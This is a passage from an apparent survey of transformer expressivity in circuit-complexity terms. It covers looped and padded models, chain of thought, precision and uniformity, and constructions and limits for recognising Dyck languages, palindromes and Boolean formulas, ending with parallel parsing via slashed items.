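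Uniformity connects the three steps. If a language is in uniform TCᵈ, a machine with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for any input length. The model can therefore compute the reduction that maps a string to the circuit paired with that string. It builds the circuit in its padding and then runs it on the string. Building the circuit alone takes about log n repetitions, so the argument doesn't work for d = 0, and TC⁰ needs the separate proof through logic.

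Since every context-free language is in AC¹, and AC¹ is inside TC¹, the equality for d = 1 already shows that log n repetitions and some polynomial amount of padding are enough to recognise all of them. But it doesn't give a useful bound on the padding, because the model has to construct a circuit and then simulate it. The 2026 proofs run a parsing algorithm directly in the padding symbols, which gives an explicit bound of n⁶.

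Raising d further covers every language in NC, the union of all the classes TCᵈ. Unless NC equals P, no value of d covers the P-complete problem of recognition when the grammar is part of the input.

These equalities also hold if the model has (log n)ᵈ separate layers instead of a repeated block, provided a machine with logarithmic memory can generate all the parameters. Svete and colleagues note that a looped model recognises the same languages with fewer parameters. Separate layers can still reduce the required depth by a constant factor, as they did for regular languages.

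### Replacing an unmasked model with a causally masked one

The constructions above often need heads that attend to later positions, which a causal mask prevents. A causally masked model can still simulate an unmasked model with a fixed number of layers ℓ and n positions by using ℓ · n padding symbols.

The proof divides the padding into ℓ blocks of n symbols, with the input as block 0. Every block starts with a copy of the unmasked model's initial vectors. In each layer, a position in block b attends to all of block b − 1, which is entirely to its left, so the causal mask hides none of it. Write hᵗ for the unmasked model's vectors after t layers. With two layers and three positions, the blocks hold the following:

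| | Input, positions 1–3 | Block 1, positions 4–6 | Block 2, positions 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After copying | h⁰ | h⁰ | h⁰ |
| After layer 1 | not needed | h¹ | h¹ |
| After layer 2 | not needed | not needed | h² |

Blocks t to ℓ hold hᵗ after t layers. This is true when t is 0. Suppose it is true after t − 1 layers. For any block b from t to ℓ, both b and b − 1 then hold the vectors hᵗ⁻¹. In the next layer, a position in block b computes its query from its own vector and takes the keys and values from block b − 1. The unmasked model uses the same query, keys and values, so the result is hᵗ. After ℓ layers, the last block holds the unmasked model's final vectors.

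Each position must still find its block and make the initial copy. At position p, the share of visible symbols that aren't blank is n/p. For each t from 1 to ℓ, the sign of 1 − t · n/p shows whether p is greater than tn, and the number of positive signs is the block number b. The place within the block is p − bn. Normalising (1 − bn/p, 1/p, −1 + bn/p, −1/p) gives the hash of p − bn, which the position uses to look up the corresponding input position and copy the initial vector.

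To restrict attention to block b − 1, the model adds a bonus to that block's scores. Because sublayers read normalised vectors, the original scores lie between −S and S for some constant S. A bonus of 3S therefore lifts every position in the block above every position outside it, while preserving the order and any ties within the block. The model needs one slot for each block number, and the number of slots is constant because ℓ is fixed. With multi-pre-norm, it can read these slots without changing the scale of the simulated vector.

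This version of the proof uses one slot per block, so the width grows with the number of layers. It therefore doesn't cover looped models, where the number of layers grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this problem in their connectivity model by allowing both kinds of head.

The reverse simulation needs more padding. Svete and Sabharwal (2025) show in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* that an unmasked model can simulate a causally masked one with padding proportional to the square of the number of positions. Their construction uses constant precision and width proportional to log n, and they say a better one may be possible. If padding can grow as any polynomial, the extra padding needed for either simulation does not affect which languages the models can recognise.

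### Chain of thought as the alternative

Chain of thought also gives a model more computation, by having it write intermediate symbols one at a time and read them back before answering. Like looping, it adds steps without adding parameters, but each step passes on only one symbol, while each repetition of a block updates the vectors at every position.

The difference is greatest when there are few steps.

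| Extra computation | Languages the model can recognise |
|---|---|
| log n steps of chain of thought | only languages in TC⁰ |
| n steps of chain of thought | all regular languages, and only context-sensitive ones |
| polynomially many steps of chain of thought | exactly P |
| log n repetitions, no padding | at least all regular languages |
| log n repetitions, polynomial padding | exactly uniform TC¹ |

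Logarithmically many written steps add so little because there are few possible transcripts. If the model writes c · log₂ n symbols from an alphabet of s symbols, there are n^(c · log₂ s) possible transcripts, which is polynomial in n. A constant-depth threshold circuit can check them all in parallel, testing whether each symbol is the one the transformer would write after the preceding ones. Only one transcript passes, and the circuit reads the answer from it.

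With a linear number of chain-of-thought steps, the model can write down the automaton's state after each input symbol, which is enough to recognise any regular language. The known construction uses projected pre-norm. The upper bound in the table is the class of context-sensitive languages, which are those a nondeterministic machine can recognise with memory proportional to n. This class is much larger than the regular languages, so there is a wide gap between the two bounds.

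For a string of a million symbols, the automaton method takes a million steps that must run one after another. The looped model needs 20 repetitions, or 169 layers in total.

Svete and Sabharwal prove a formal version of this advantage for masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and can fill in many of them at each step. With log n steps and n output symbols, such a model can recognise every regular language. Chain of thought with log n steps can't recognise the regular languages that are complete for NC¹, such as W(S₅), unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. They call this the "sequentiality bottleneck" of chain of thought. They also prove that masked diffusion models are equivalent to padded looped transformers at constant precision, up to a logarithmic factor in the padding, if the looped models receive the same random noise.

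The advantage depends on the problem having parallel structure. Unless NC equals P, (log n)ᵈ repetitions are too few to solve any P-complete problem, whatever the constant d, while polynomially long chains of thought can solve all such problems. For these problems, Svete and Sabharwal expect ordinary chain of thought to be more efficient than masked diffusion, partly because a causally masked model can reuse its earlier computations when it writes the next symbol. They also point out that looped models have a disadvantage in training, because the training signal comes only from the final answer and the model has to learn the intermediate steps without direct supervision.

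## Width, precision and uniformity

The equalities with TCᵈ in the previous section assume a fixed width and numbers of about log N bits. One could instead keep the numbers short and let the width grow with the input, or let both grow. With padding, almost all of these choices lead to one of two series of classes, depending on the precision.

### Log N bits to name a position

Let D be the width of a model and b its precision, the number of bits in each number. Svete and colleagues call the product V = D · b the volume. It measures how many bits each position can store. (Kolaitis and Sengupta use the word "width" for a similar product that also includes the number of heads.)

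V bits have 2ⱽ possible settings, so a model needs a volume V of at least log₂ N to give N positions different encodings. A model with volume 3 and no causal mask has only eight encodings, so at least two positions in a string of nine symbols share one. Swapping the symbols at those two positions swaps their vectors and, apart from rounding effects, leaves the vectors at all other positions unchanged. A causal mask provides some information about order even when the volume is too small, as in Li and Cotterell's fixed-precision models, but those models recognise only the languages of a two-variable logic.

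Deployed models have more than enough volume to number their positions. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has a volume of 65,536, and 17 bits are enough to number 128,000 positions. The condition concerns how volume grows with length, because any fixed volume is too small beyond some length. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, defend letting the width grow by pointing to Meta's Llama models. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta doubled the width of the largest model and raised the context window from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens.

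### Many short numbers or a few long ones

London and Kanade keep precision constant and make the width proportional to log N. Each number has a sign, b bits before the binary point and b bits after it. The largest number is B = 2ᵇ − 2⁻ᵇ, which is 15.9375 when b = 4. Any sum that would exceed B becomes B.

The position encoding contains the position in binary, with −1 in place of 0. To find position 5, which is 101 in binary, the query contains B, −B and B, with an extra −B after each. Each position's key contains that position's code, with a 1 after each entry. The model adds the products from left to right, and the table shows the running total after each one.

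| Key | Bit 1 | Extra | Bit 2 | Extra | Bit 3 | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 5 (101) | B | 0 | B | 0 | B | 0 |
| Position 1 (001) | −B | −B | 0 | −B | 0 | −B |

The right position scores 0 and every other position scores −B. Softmax turns these scores into exp(0) = 1 and exp(−B), which rounds to 0, so the head attends only to position 5. The order of the terms matters because if the model added all three bits first, the total for position 5 would stop at B, and subtracting B three times would then bring it down to −B.

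With fixed width, each number has to hold more. Svete and colleagues encode position n as the pair

(√(1/n), √(1 − 1/n))

which has length 1. As with the layer-norm hash, the product of two such pairs is highest when they are equal. Their proof guarantees a gap of at least 1/(2N⁴) before rounding, and the lookup needs about 6 log₂ N bits after the binary point. For a million positions that is 120 bits, whereas the binary code needs 20 entries of a few bits each, plus the 20 extra ones.

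### Why counting needs growing numbers

Both encodings let a head find one position. They differ in what the head can do when it attends to many. Take b = 4 again, and a head that attends equally to 1,000 positions. Softmax should divide by 1,000, but the sum of the exponentials stops at 15.9375, so each weight rounds to 1/16 instead of being 1/1,000. If the value at each position is 0 or 1, the head returns the following:

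| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 254 | 255 | 499 | 501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 15.875 | 15.9375 | 15.9375 | 15.9375 |

The head can detect whether there is any 1, as an OR gate does, or any 0, which is enough to compute AND. But it can't distinguish 499 ones from 501, as a majority gate must. With b bits on each side of the binary point, the results stop changing at 4ᵇ − 1 ones, so b must grow in proportion to log N for the head to count to N this way.

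Choosing the values more cleverly doesn't help. When b is 4, the running total has only 511 possible values, so a finite automaton can track it. Because the total stops at its limits instead of wrapping around, this automaton can't count modulo any number, so the languages it recognises are star-free. London and Kanade use this to show that AC⁰ circuits can compute the sums.

The way numbers overflow is therefore part of the model's definition. London and Kanade note that if sums wrapped around instead, the models could still recognise everything in AC⁰, but the upper bound would rise to ACC⁰. In Li and Cotterell's version of fixed precision, weights spread over too many positions round to 0, which is why detecting a single earlier symbol took two layers there. Svete and colleagues warn that their results, especially the upper bounds, may not hold for floating-point numbers.

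### Two columns of results

The table gives Svete and colleagues' results for models with polynomial padding and at most polynomial width. A circuit family is logspace-uniform if a machine with memory proportional to log N can build it. First-order uniformity is stricter and requires that a formula of first-order logic describe how the gates are connected.

| Repetitions of the block | Constant precision, width at least about log N | Precision at least about log N, any width |
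|---|---|---|
| a fixed number | logspace-uniform AC⁰ | logspace-uniform TC⁰ |
| (log N)ᵈ, with d at least 1 | first-order-uniform ACᵈ | first-order-uniform TCᵈ |

Every entry holds for both softmax and average-hard attention. London and Kanade proved the first row for softmax models whose width is proportional to log N. Svete and colleagues then showed that fixed width is enough when precision grows, and that polynomial width and precision don't enlarge the class of languages recognised, so all the models in between must recognise the same class. The results don't cover precision that grows more slowly than log N.

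In the first row, the two columns certainly differ, because AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰. A fixed-width model with log precision can recognise all the languages that a constant-precision model with width log N can, plus others, although both have a volume of about log N.

In the second row, ACᵈ is contained in TCᵈ but is not known to be smaller, so higher precision may add no power once the block repeats. Context-free languages don't need it, because they all lie in AC¹. A transformer with constant precision, padding and log N repetitions can recognise any of them if its width grows with log N. Jerad and colleagues instead use fixed width and log precision, so the same parameters work for every length.

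London and Kanade point out that 32-bit numbers have more than log N bits at any realistic length, so log precision describes deployed models that use them reasonably well. Models that store numbers in 8 or 4 bits are closer to the left-hand column, but only if their activations, the numbers computed while the model runs, are that short. With short weights and longer activations, a padded model can still reach TC⁰ if its feedforward layers can compare numbers exactly.

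### A separate model for each length

When the width depends on N, the matrix sizes do too, so each input length needs its own model. The theory is then about a family of models, and it does not work unless that family is restricted.

Given a numbering of all Turing machines, no algorithm can decide the language that contains the string of N ones exactly when the Nth machine halts. An unrestricted family of transformers can recognise this language, because the model for length N needs only one stored constant, which is +1 if the Nth machine halts and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier accepts if the constant is positive. All these models exist, but no procedure can produce the right one for every N.

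London and Kanade rule this out by requiring logspace-uniform families. One machine receives N, written as a string of N ones, and outputs the model's parameters. A second machine receives the same string and a position in binary, and outputs that position's encoding. Both may use only memory proportional to log N. Full uniformity is a stricter condition, under which a single set of parameters and a single position encoding work for every length. The MAJORITY model from earlier is fully uniform, since its width is always 5 and only the number of bits in its activations has to grow.

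Logspace-uniform families can store precomputed results in the position encodings. The log-precision proofs use the layer-norm hash to compute which block of padding a position belongs to and where it lies within the block. This method isn't available at constant precision, so Svete and colleagues have the second machine do the division and write the quotient and remainder into the encoding. They suspect that with simpler encodings, constant-precision models would gain less from looping.

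### Looping makes the two kinds equally strong

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that fully uniform models with fixed depth and padding recognise exactly first-order-uniform TC⁰. Logspace-uniform models with fixed depth recognise exactly logspace-uniform TC⁰, which contains the first class and may be larger. It may be larger because the machine that builds the model could compute some property of N that constant-depth circuits can't, then store the answer in the parameters.

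Once the block repeats log N times, a fully uniform model no longer needs this help. As in the proof for TCᵈ, it can do the machine's work itself by building the right circuit in its padding and then running it. Svete and colleagues call this a "uniformity collapse".

Merrill and Sabharwal noticed the effect when their theorem implied that building the circuits with a nondeterministic logspace machine gives the same classes TCᵈ as building them with a deterministic one, which looked suspicious. They checked this with a separate proof that doesn't involve transformers. It shows that a more powerful builder doesn't let the circuits recognise any more languages if they can already carry out the builder's computation and evaluate other circuits of their own kind. For the same reason, polynomial-size circuits recognise the same languages whether a logspace machine or a polynomial-time machine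 builds them.

For transformers, the equivalence holds with log precision and average-hard attention. At constant precision, a fully uniform family has too little volume because its width can't grow. With softmax attention, the temperature in the known simulation depends on N, so the resulting family is logspace-uniform but not fully uniform.

### Width doesn't replace depth

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth model stays in logspace-uniform TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially in N, provided a logspace machine can compute the weights. Svete and colleagues extend this to polynomial precision. With width D, an attention score is a sum of D products. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute this sum, as in Chiang's upper bound, so a wider layer needs a larger circuit, but the circuit's depth does not grow with N.

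Unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a fixed-depth model therefore needs more than polynomial width to recognise W(S₅). A fixed-width model can recognise W(S₅) by repeating its block about log N times.

### What changes without padding

All the upper bounds also apply to models without padding, since they are padded models with no blanks. The equalities don't carry over. Softmax attention can simulate average-hard attention at log precision without padding, but the proof of the converse converts the softmax model into a circuit, which the average-hard model needs padding to simulate. The proof of the uniformity collapse also relies on storing a circuit in the padding.

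Svete and colleagues expect unpadded models with constant precision and width log N to miss some languages in AC⁰, just as unpadded models with a volume of about log N are conjectured to miss some in TC⁰. In both cases, the reasoning is that a circuit whose size is a fixed power of N can simulate the model, while AC⁰ and TC⁰ allow circuits whose size is any power of N. Adding layers doesn't help, because it multiplies the circuit's size by a constant and leaves the power unchanged.

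London and Kanade proved the AC⁰ part for families with no uniformity requirement. Their result for uniform families is weaker. At any fixed depth, padding lets constant-precision models recognise more languages, but the proof uses a quasi-polynomial number of blanks, 2 to the power (log N)ᶜ, which grows faster than any polynomial when c > 1.

The known lower bounds for TC⁰ are far too weak to show that there is any function an unpadded model can't compute. The best ones that London and Kanade cite show that some functions need threshold circuits with at least Nᶜ wires, where c is slightly above 1 and approaches 1 as the depth increases. A circuit that simulates attention between all pairs of positions already has at least about N² wires.

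It also remains open whether polynomial width or precision could replace padding. Svete and colleagues consider this less interesting, partly because a model whose width grows can't keep the same parameters for every input length.

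## Context-free languages within reach of fixed depth

Recognising many context-free languages doesn't require repeated layers. A model with a fixed number of layers can recognise aⁿbⁿ, the Dyck languages and palindromes for strings of any length, because each position can check its own part of the string after a count or a lookup. A fixed number of layers is probably not enough when the result for an outer part of the string depends on results for the parts inside it, as when evaluating Boolean formulas.

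### Counting for aⁿbⁿ and Dyck(1)

A string belongs to aⁿbⁿ if it has as many a's as b's and no a comes after a b. Two layers with a causal mask can check both conditions. In the first layer, uniform attention computes, for each position i, the share of b's among the first i symbols and the share of a's minus the share of b's. The layer marks an error at position i if the symbol there is an a and the share of b's is above 0. The sign test from the section on normalisation makes this check exact, however small the share is. In the second layer, attention from the end marker averages the error marks. The model accepts if this average and the difference in shares at the end marker are both 0.

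The table shows the counts before division, with aabb on the left and abab on the right.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | a | b | b | a | b | a | b |
| a's minus b's so far | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Error | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

Both strings end with a difference of 0, but the model rejects abab because of the a at position 3.

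For Dyck(1), a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. The model computes the same difference but marks an error wherever it falls below 0. The difference never falls below 0 in (()) or (), so the model accepts both.

Recognising aⁿbⁿ doesn't require counting. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) sketches a recogniser with unique-hard attention and position encodings. One head finds the length N, and another searches for a symbol in the wrong half. A version that also handles odd lengths rejects any a after position N/2 and any b before position N/2 + 1. If N is odd, the middle position breaks one of these rules whichever symbol it holds. The method works because a single misplaced symbol rules a string out. In Dyck(1), whether a bracket is misplaced depends on how many brackets of each kind come before it, and unique-hard attention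 can't count them.

### Matching brackets of several types

With several types of bracket, the model must also check that each closing bracket has the same type as its partner. To find the partner, it gives each bracket a level. An opening bracket's level is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, counted up to and including that bracket. For a closing bracket, the model adds 1 to this difference so that partners have the same level. Each closing bracket then attends to the latest earlier opening bracket at its level, and the model compares their types.

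For the string `()[(])`, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | [ | ( | ] | ) |
| Opening minus closing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Partner | | 1 | | | 4 | 3 |
| Same type | | yes | | | no | no |

A closing bracket's partner is the latest opening bracket at the same level, because any bracket that opens between two partners has a higher level. The first closing bracket with nothing to close has level 0, where the only match is the start marker, so the comparison fails. Later comparisons may be incorrect, but this first error is enough to reject the string.

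Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, carry this out in five layers with softmax attention, a causal mask and no position encodings:

1. Each position computes a code for its own position. If all scores are equal and the start marker is position 0, position i receives 1/(i + 1) from the start marker and i/(i + 1) from the other symbols. Normalising this pair gives (1, i)/√(i² + 1), the same two numbers as in the layer-norm hash of i.
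2. Each position computes the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones.
3. It computes the same number plus 1.
4. Each closing bracket attends to the nearest opening bracket at its level and compares types.
5. The last position checks that there are no errors and that the final difference is 0.

The width grows only with log k because the model stores each bracket's type as a binary number, so four types need two dimensions.

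The construction normalises the vector inside each feedforward sublayer, just after the first matrix. This has much the same effect as projected pre-norm, since the matrix can select which dimensions to normalise. Hayakawa and Sato don't know whether their proof needs this placement. They assume infinitely precise numbers and leave open whether floating-point numbers would be enough. Without a start marker, the construction needs nine layers and can create a substitute for the marker only if the first two symbols differ.

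If each type of bracket only has to balance on its own, three layers are enough, because the model no longer has to match each closing bracket with its opening one. The language then includes strings such as `([)]`. With two or more bracket types it isn't context-free, as Strobl and colleagues note, yet it takes fewer layers here than Dyck(k) does.

### Brackets with a limit on nesting

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, study Dyck(k, D), the strings in Dyck(k) whose brackets nest at most D deep. They argue that this is a better model of natural language than Dyck(k), since clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely nest more than three deep.

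Their recogniser uses unique-hard attention and has D + 1 layers. In each of the first D layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on each side. When an opening bracket and a closing bracket attend to each other, the layer marks both as matched if they have the same type and records an error if they don't. Each layer therefore matches the innermost remaining pairs. In `([]())`, the first layer matches positions 2 and 3 and positions 4 and 5, and the second matches positions 1 and 6. The last layer rejects the string if there is an error or an unmatched bracket.

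To search to the left, a head gives position j the score j/n, minus 1 if the bracket there is already matched. In the second layer of the example, if we ignore the markers and set n to 6, the head at position 6 gives positions 1 to 5 the scores 1/6, −4/6, −3/6, −2/6 and −1/6. The highest score is at position 1, which holds the matching bracket.

Yao and colleagues also state that a hard-attention network can't recognise even Dyck(k, 2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n. This can't be true for every way of breaking ties. Dyck(k, 2) is star-free, so by the theorem of Yang, Chiang and Angluin, a strictly masked model with constant precision can recognise it when ties go to the rightmost position.

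Their second network has two layers, whatever the value of D, and generates the language instead of recognising it. This means that it gives each permitted next symbol a probability of at least some fixed amount, and gives less to at least one symbol of every string outside the language. The first layer computes the depth d and normalises the pair (D + 2 − d, d), so each depth has its own direction. Write uᵢ for the result at position i. In the second layer, position i gives position j the score

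20D² (uᵢ · uⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

where oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. An opening bracket at the same depth scores 20D² + 2 + j/n, and every other bracket scores at most 20D² + 1. The head therefore finds the latest bracket that is still open, which determines the type of closing bracket that may come next. A third layer turns the network into a recogniser.

Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network, but its second layer uses a hard-attention head. The scores of two candidates at the same depth can differ by as little as 2/n, so softmax can replace this head only if the scores are multiplied by a factor that grows with n.

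The same method can generate the full Dyck(k), with n in place of D. Fixed weights can't supply a factor of 20n², but dividing the whole score by n² removes the need for it and turns the bonus j/n into j/n³. This is presumably why the extended version uses i/n³ as a position encoding. The extended version also needs n as an input. The paper only outlines this proof.

A transformer can also recognise Dyck(k, D) by counting, with a depth that doesn't depend on D. Altabaa and colleagues give a C-RASP program whose counts are nested at most three deep, though the number of counts grows with kD. For each bracket type and level, the program compares the number of opening and closing brackets. It rejects `([)]` because level 2 has a closing round bracket but no opening one.

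### Grammars without recursion

Dyck languages have very simple grammars. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers grammars that can have many more rules but no recursion. In these grammars, every path from the root of a parse tree to a leaf has the same length d, and all rules for a given nonterminal have the same number of symbols on the right-hand side.

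Such a grammar generates only finitely many strings, so a lookup table could store them all. The theorem matters because a transformer can be much smaller than that table. For a grammar of depth d, it needs d attention layers followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers to predict which words can come next. If every nonterminal has three children, a grammar of depth 6 produces sentences of 729 words, and the transformer needs 6 attention layers and 37 feedforward layers. An equivalent finite automaton may need a number of states that grows exponentially with d.

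The model works from the leaves upwards. For each possible tree shape, one head per layer collects the children of a node, and the feedforward sublayer looks up which nonterminal produces them. The later feedforward layers go back down the tree to find which words may follow. The heads' attention weights depend only on position, not on comparisons between queries and keys, and the model stores them up to a maximum length.

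The main limitation is the number of tree shapes, since each layer needs a separate head for each one. Suppose each level between the root and the words has one nonterminal with two children and one with three, and the rules allow every combination. If the root has two children, a grammar of depth 4 already has 1,872² shapes, or about 3.5 million. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't tight for real collections of parsed sentences. The theorem is therefore most useful for grammars with few tree shapes, and it doesn't cover any infinite context-free language.

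### Hahn's impossibility results

Hahn proved that transformers with unique-hard attention can't recognise Dyck(1), and therefore can't recognise Dyck(2). His proof fixes a small fraction of the input symbols so that they attract the attention of every head. The output then depends on only a constant number of the remaining symbols. For Dyck(1), he also makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing ones. The remaining symbols can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but nearly all of them have no effect on the output.

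This argument doesn't apply to Dyck(k, D), because so many opening brackets in a row would exceed any fixed depth limit. It also doesn't apply to models that can average, such as the counting model for Dyck(1).

His result for softmax attention limits how confident the model's predictions can be. He assumes that the functions inside the model are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. Changing any one symbol except the last then changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the string's length, n. In Dyck(2), changing one earlier bracket can change the only permitted closing bracket from ) to ]. On long strings, the model makes almost the same prediction in both cases, so it can't choose the bracket type better than chance. Its cross-entropy, which measures how much probability it gives to the right answers, therefore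 stays at least a fixed amount above the best possible value.

A recogniser can be right with very little confidence. If a string of 1,001 bits has one more 1 than 0s, the MAJORITY model from earlier outputs 1/1,003. The sigmoid function turns this into a probability of about 0.50025, which is enough to accept the string. But the cross-entropy is about 0.999 bits, almost the same as the 1 bit for a coin toss.

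The results on generating Dyck(k) require the model to clearly favour the right closing bracket at every length. They depend on layer normalisation with ε = 0, which isn't Lipschitz-continuous. Yao and colleagues note that it can magnify a difference by a factor proportional to n, which cancels the division by n in Hahn's bound. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses layer normalisation in the same way to bring the cross-entropy for PARITY arbitrarily close to 0.

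| Result | Attention | Assumption that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn: can't recognise Dyck(1) | unique-hard | each head reads one position, and nesting has no limit |
| Yao and colleagues: recognise Dyck(k, D) | unique-hard | nesting has a limit |
| Hahn: can't predict Dyck(2) with near-optimal cross-entropy | softmax | Lipschitz-continuous functions |
| Yao and colleagues: generate Dyck(k) | softmax and hard | normalisation with ε = 0, and n as an input |
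| Hayakawa and Sato: recognise and generate Dyck(k) | softmax | normalisation with ε = 0, and infinite precision |

Deployed models use a positive ε, which makes normalisation Lipschitz-continuous again. Hahn's limit on confidence therefore still applies to them on long enough strings.

### Palindromes and precision

The two-layer palindrome recogniser described earlier compares each symbol with the symbol at the mirrored position, but has no causal mask. With a causal mask, a transformer can compute the string's length only at padding symbols after the string, not at positions inside it.

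With N padding symbols, the j-th symbol computes the hashes of j and N + 1 − j by counting. Two heads look up the input symbols at these positions, and a feedforward sublayer records whether the two symbols differ. The last position averages these records, and the model accepts if the average is 0. On abcca, the second and fourth padding symbols both compare b with c, so the model rejects the string. The number of layers doesn't depend on N.

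The lookups determine how much precision the model needs. Jerad and colleagues assume log precision partly because it lets a model store positions and test them for equality. For a string of 1,000 symbols, the hashes need about 41 bits after the binary point. For palindromes, constant precision is also enough if the width grows with log N, because the model only has to detect whether there is any mismatch. Constant precision isn't enough for Dyck(1), even with the extra width and padding, because Dyck(1) lies outside AC⁰.

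### Boolean formulas and the limit of fixed depth

Unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, no fixed-depth transformer with log precision can recognise the context-free language of true Boolean formulas (see the background section), so fixed depth isn't enough for all context-free languages.

The regular language W(S₅) already gives the same limit, but Boolean formulas show why nested structure is difficult. Matching their brackets is no harder than recognising Dyck(1), and each operator can then look up its arguments. But a transformer can't evaluate an operator until it has the values of those arguments. If each layer evaluates one level of nesting, the number of layers grows with the nesting depth, which can be proportional to N.

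A deeply nested formula is still easy to evaluate if every ∧ and ∨ has a constant as one of its arguments. Then ∧1 and ∨0 leave the other argument unchanged, ∧0 and ∨1 fix the result, and ¬ flips its argument. With enough padding, a model can use constant depth to find the outermost operation that fixes the result and count the negations outside it. In (¬((0∨1)∧1)), that operation is ∨1, which gives 1, and the one negation outside it turns this into 0. The hard formulas contain operators whose arguments are both large.

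Even if TC⁰ equalled NC¹, fixed depth would probably not be enough for every context-free language, because Sudborough's NL-complete language is probably outside NC¹.

Fixed-depth models with polynomial padding match uniform TC⁰ exactly, so they can't evaluate Boolean formulas unless uniform TC⁰ equals NC¹. Removing this condition would be very difficult, because it would require proving that the two classes differ. Hahn gave a similar obstacle as the reason his softmax result limits cross-entropy and not accuracy.

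The limit also concerns strings of unbounded length. If there is a maximum length, the language is finite, and a fixed-depth model could in principle store every answer. This quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 10⁴² strings of length 50 over the seven symbols used in formulas. Strobl and colleagues argue that unbounded lengths are worth studying partly because the maximum length in practice keeps growing. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which a model with a given number of layers would first fail.

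## A parallel parsing algorithm for any context-free grammar

To recognise an arbitrary context-free language, an algorithm has to find out which nonterminals derive which substrings. The standard method works from short substrings to long ones, so it needs about N rounds even if it handles many substrings at once. The algorithm that Jerad and colleagues run on a transformer needs only about log N rounds, because it can check the outer part of a parse tree before the inner part.

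### Why the CKY algorithm is slow in parallel

The standard method is the CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger, who published versions of it between 1965 and 1969. It takes a grammar in Chomsky normal form and fills in a table that lists, for every substring, the nonterminals that derive it. For a single symbol a, it enters every A that has a rule A → a. For a longer substring, it tries every split into two parts and enters A if there is a rule A → BC where B derives the left part and C derives the right part.

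A string of N symbols has N(N + 1)/2 stretches, and there are (N³ − N)/6 ways to choose a stretch and a point to split it. For a fixed grammar, each of these takes constant work, so the running time is cubic in N.

The background section gave a grammar for aⁿbⁿ with the rules S → AT, S → AB, T → SB, A → a and B → b. On aabb, CKY makes the following entries:

| Length of stretch | Entries |
|---|---|
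| 1 | A for each a, B for each b |
| 2 | S for the ab in the middle |
| 3 | T for the last three symbols, abb |
| 4 | S for aabb |

A parallel machine can fill in the table entries for all substrings of the same length at once, but it still needs one round for each length. *Parallel Parsing of Context-Free Languages on an Array of Processors* describes a table-filling parser that takes linear time on unambiguous grammars. Computing each entry as soon as its parts are ready doesn't help with aⁿbⁿ, because the parse tree has N levels and the entry for each level depends on the one below it. A looped transformer that worked this way would have to repeat its block about N times.

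### Items and slashed items

An item (i, A, j] is the claim that the nonterminal A derives symbols i + 1 to j of the string. The round bracket means that symbol i is excluded. The neighbouring items (i, B, k] and (k, C, j] therefore share the index k and together cover the same symbols as (i, A, j]. The string belongs to the language exactly when (0, S, N] is true.

A slashed item (i, X, j]/(p, Y, q] means that X derives symbols i + 1 to p, then the nonterminal Y, then symbols q + 1 to j. It describes a tree with a hole at Y. Rytter (1987) uses the same idea in *Parallel Time O(log n) Recognition of Unambiguous Context-free Languages* and describes it as a syntactic tree with a gap.

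On aabb, for example, (0, S, 4]/(1, T, 4] is true because S ⇒ AT ⇒ aT. The symbols inside the hole don't affect this, so the same item is true for abbb, although T doesn't derive bbb and abbb isn't in the language. An algorithm can therefore check the slashed item and the contents of its hole at the same time.

### SPLIT and GAP

For an item that covers a single symbol, the algorithm checks whether the grammar has the right rule. It can establish a longer item (i, A, j] in two ways:

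- SPLIT uses a rule A → BC and a position k between i and j. It requires (i, B, k] and (k, C, j]. This is the step that CKY uses.
- GAP uses a nonterminal Y and a shorter stretch from k to ℓ inside the original one. It requires (i, A, j]/(k, Y, ℓ] and (k, Y, ℓ]. This cuts the subtree under Y out of the parse tree.

Both also work on a slashed item (i, X, j]/(p, Y, q]. SPLIT divides it at the root, which leaves the hole in one of the two children, so it requires one slashed item and one ordinary item. GAP cuts at some node Z between the root and the hole, and requires

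(i, X, j]/(k, Z, ℓ] and (k, Z, ℓ]/(p, Y, q]

The simplest slashed items have only one symbol outside the hole. If that symbol is the last one, wⱼ, the algorithm looks for a rule X → YZ with Z → wⱼ. (The printed algorithm mistakenly has wᵢ here, but the correctness proof has wⱼ.) If it is the first one, the algorithm looks for a rule X → ZY where Z produces that symbol.

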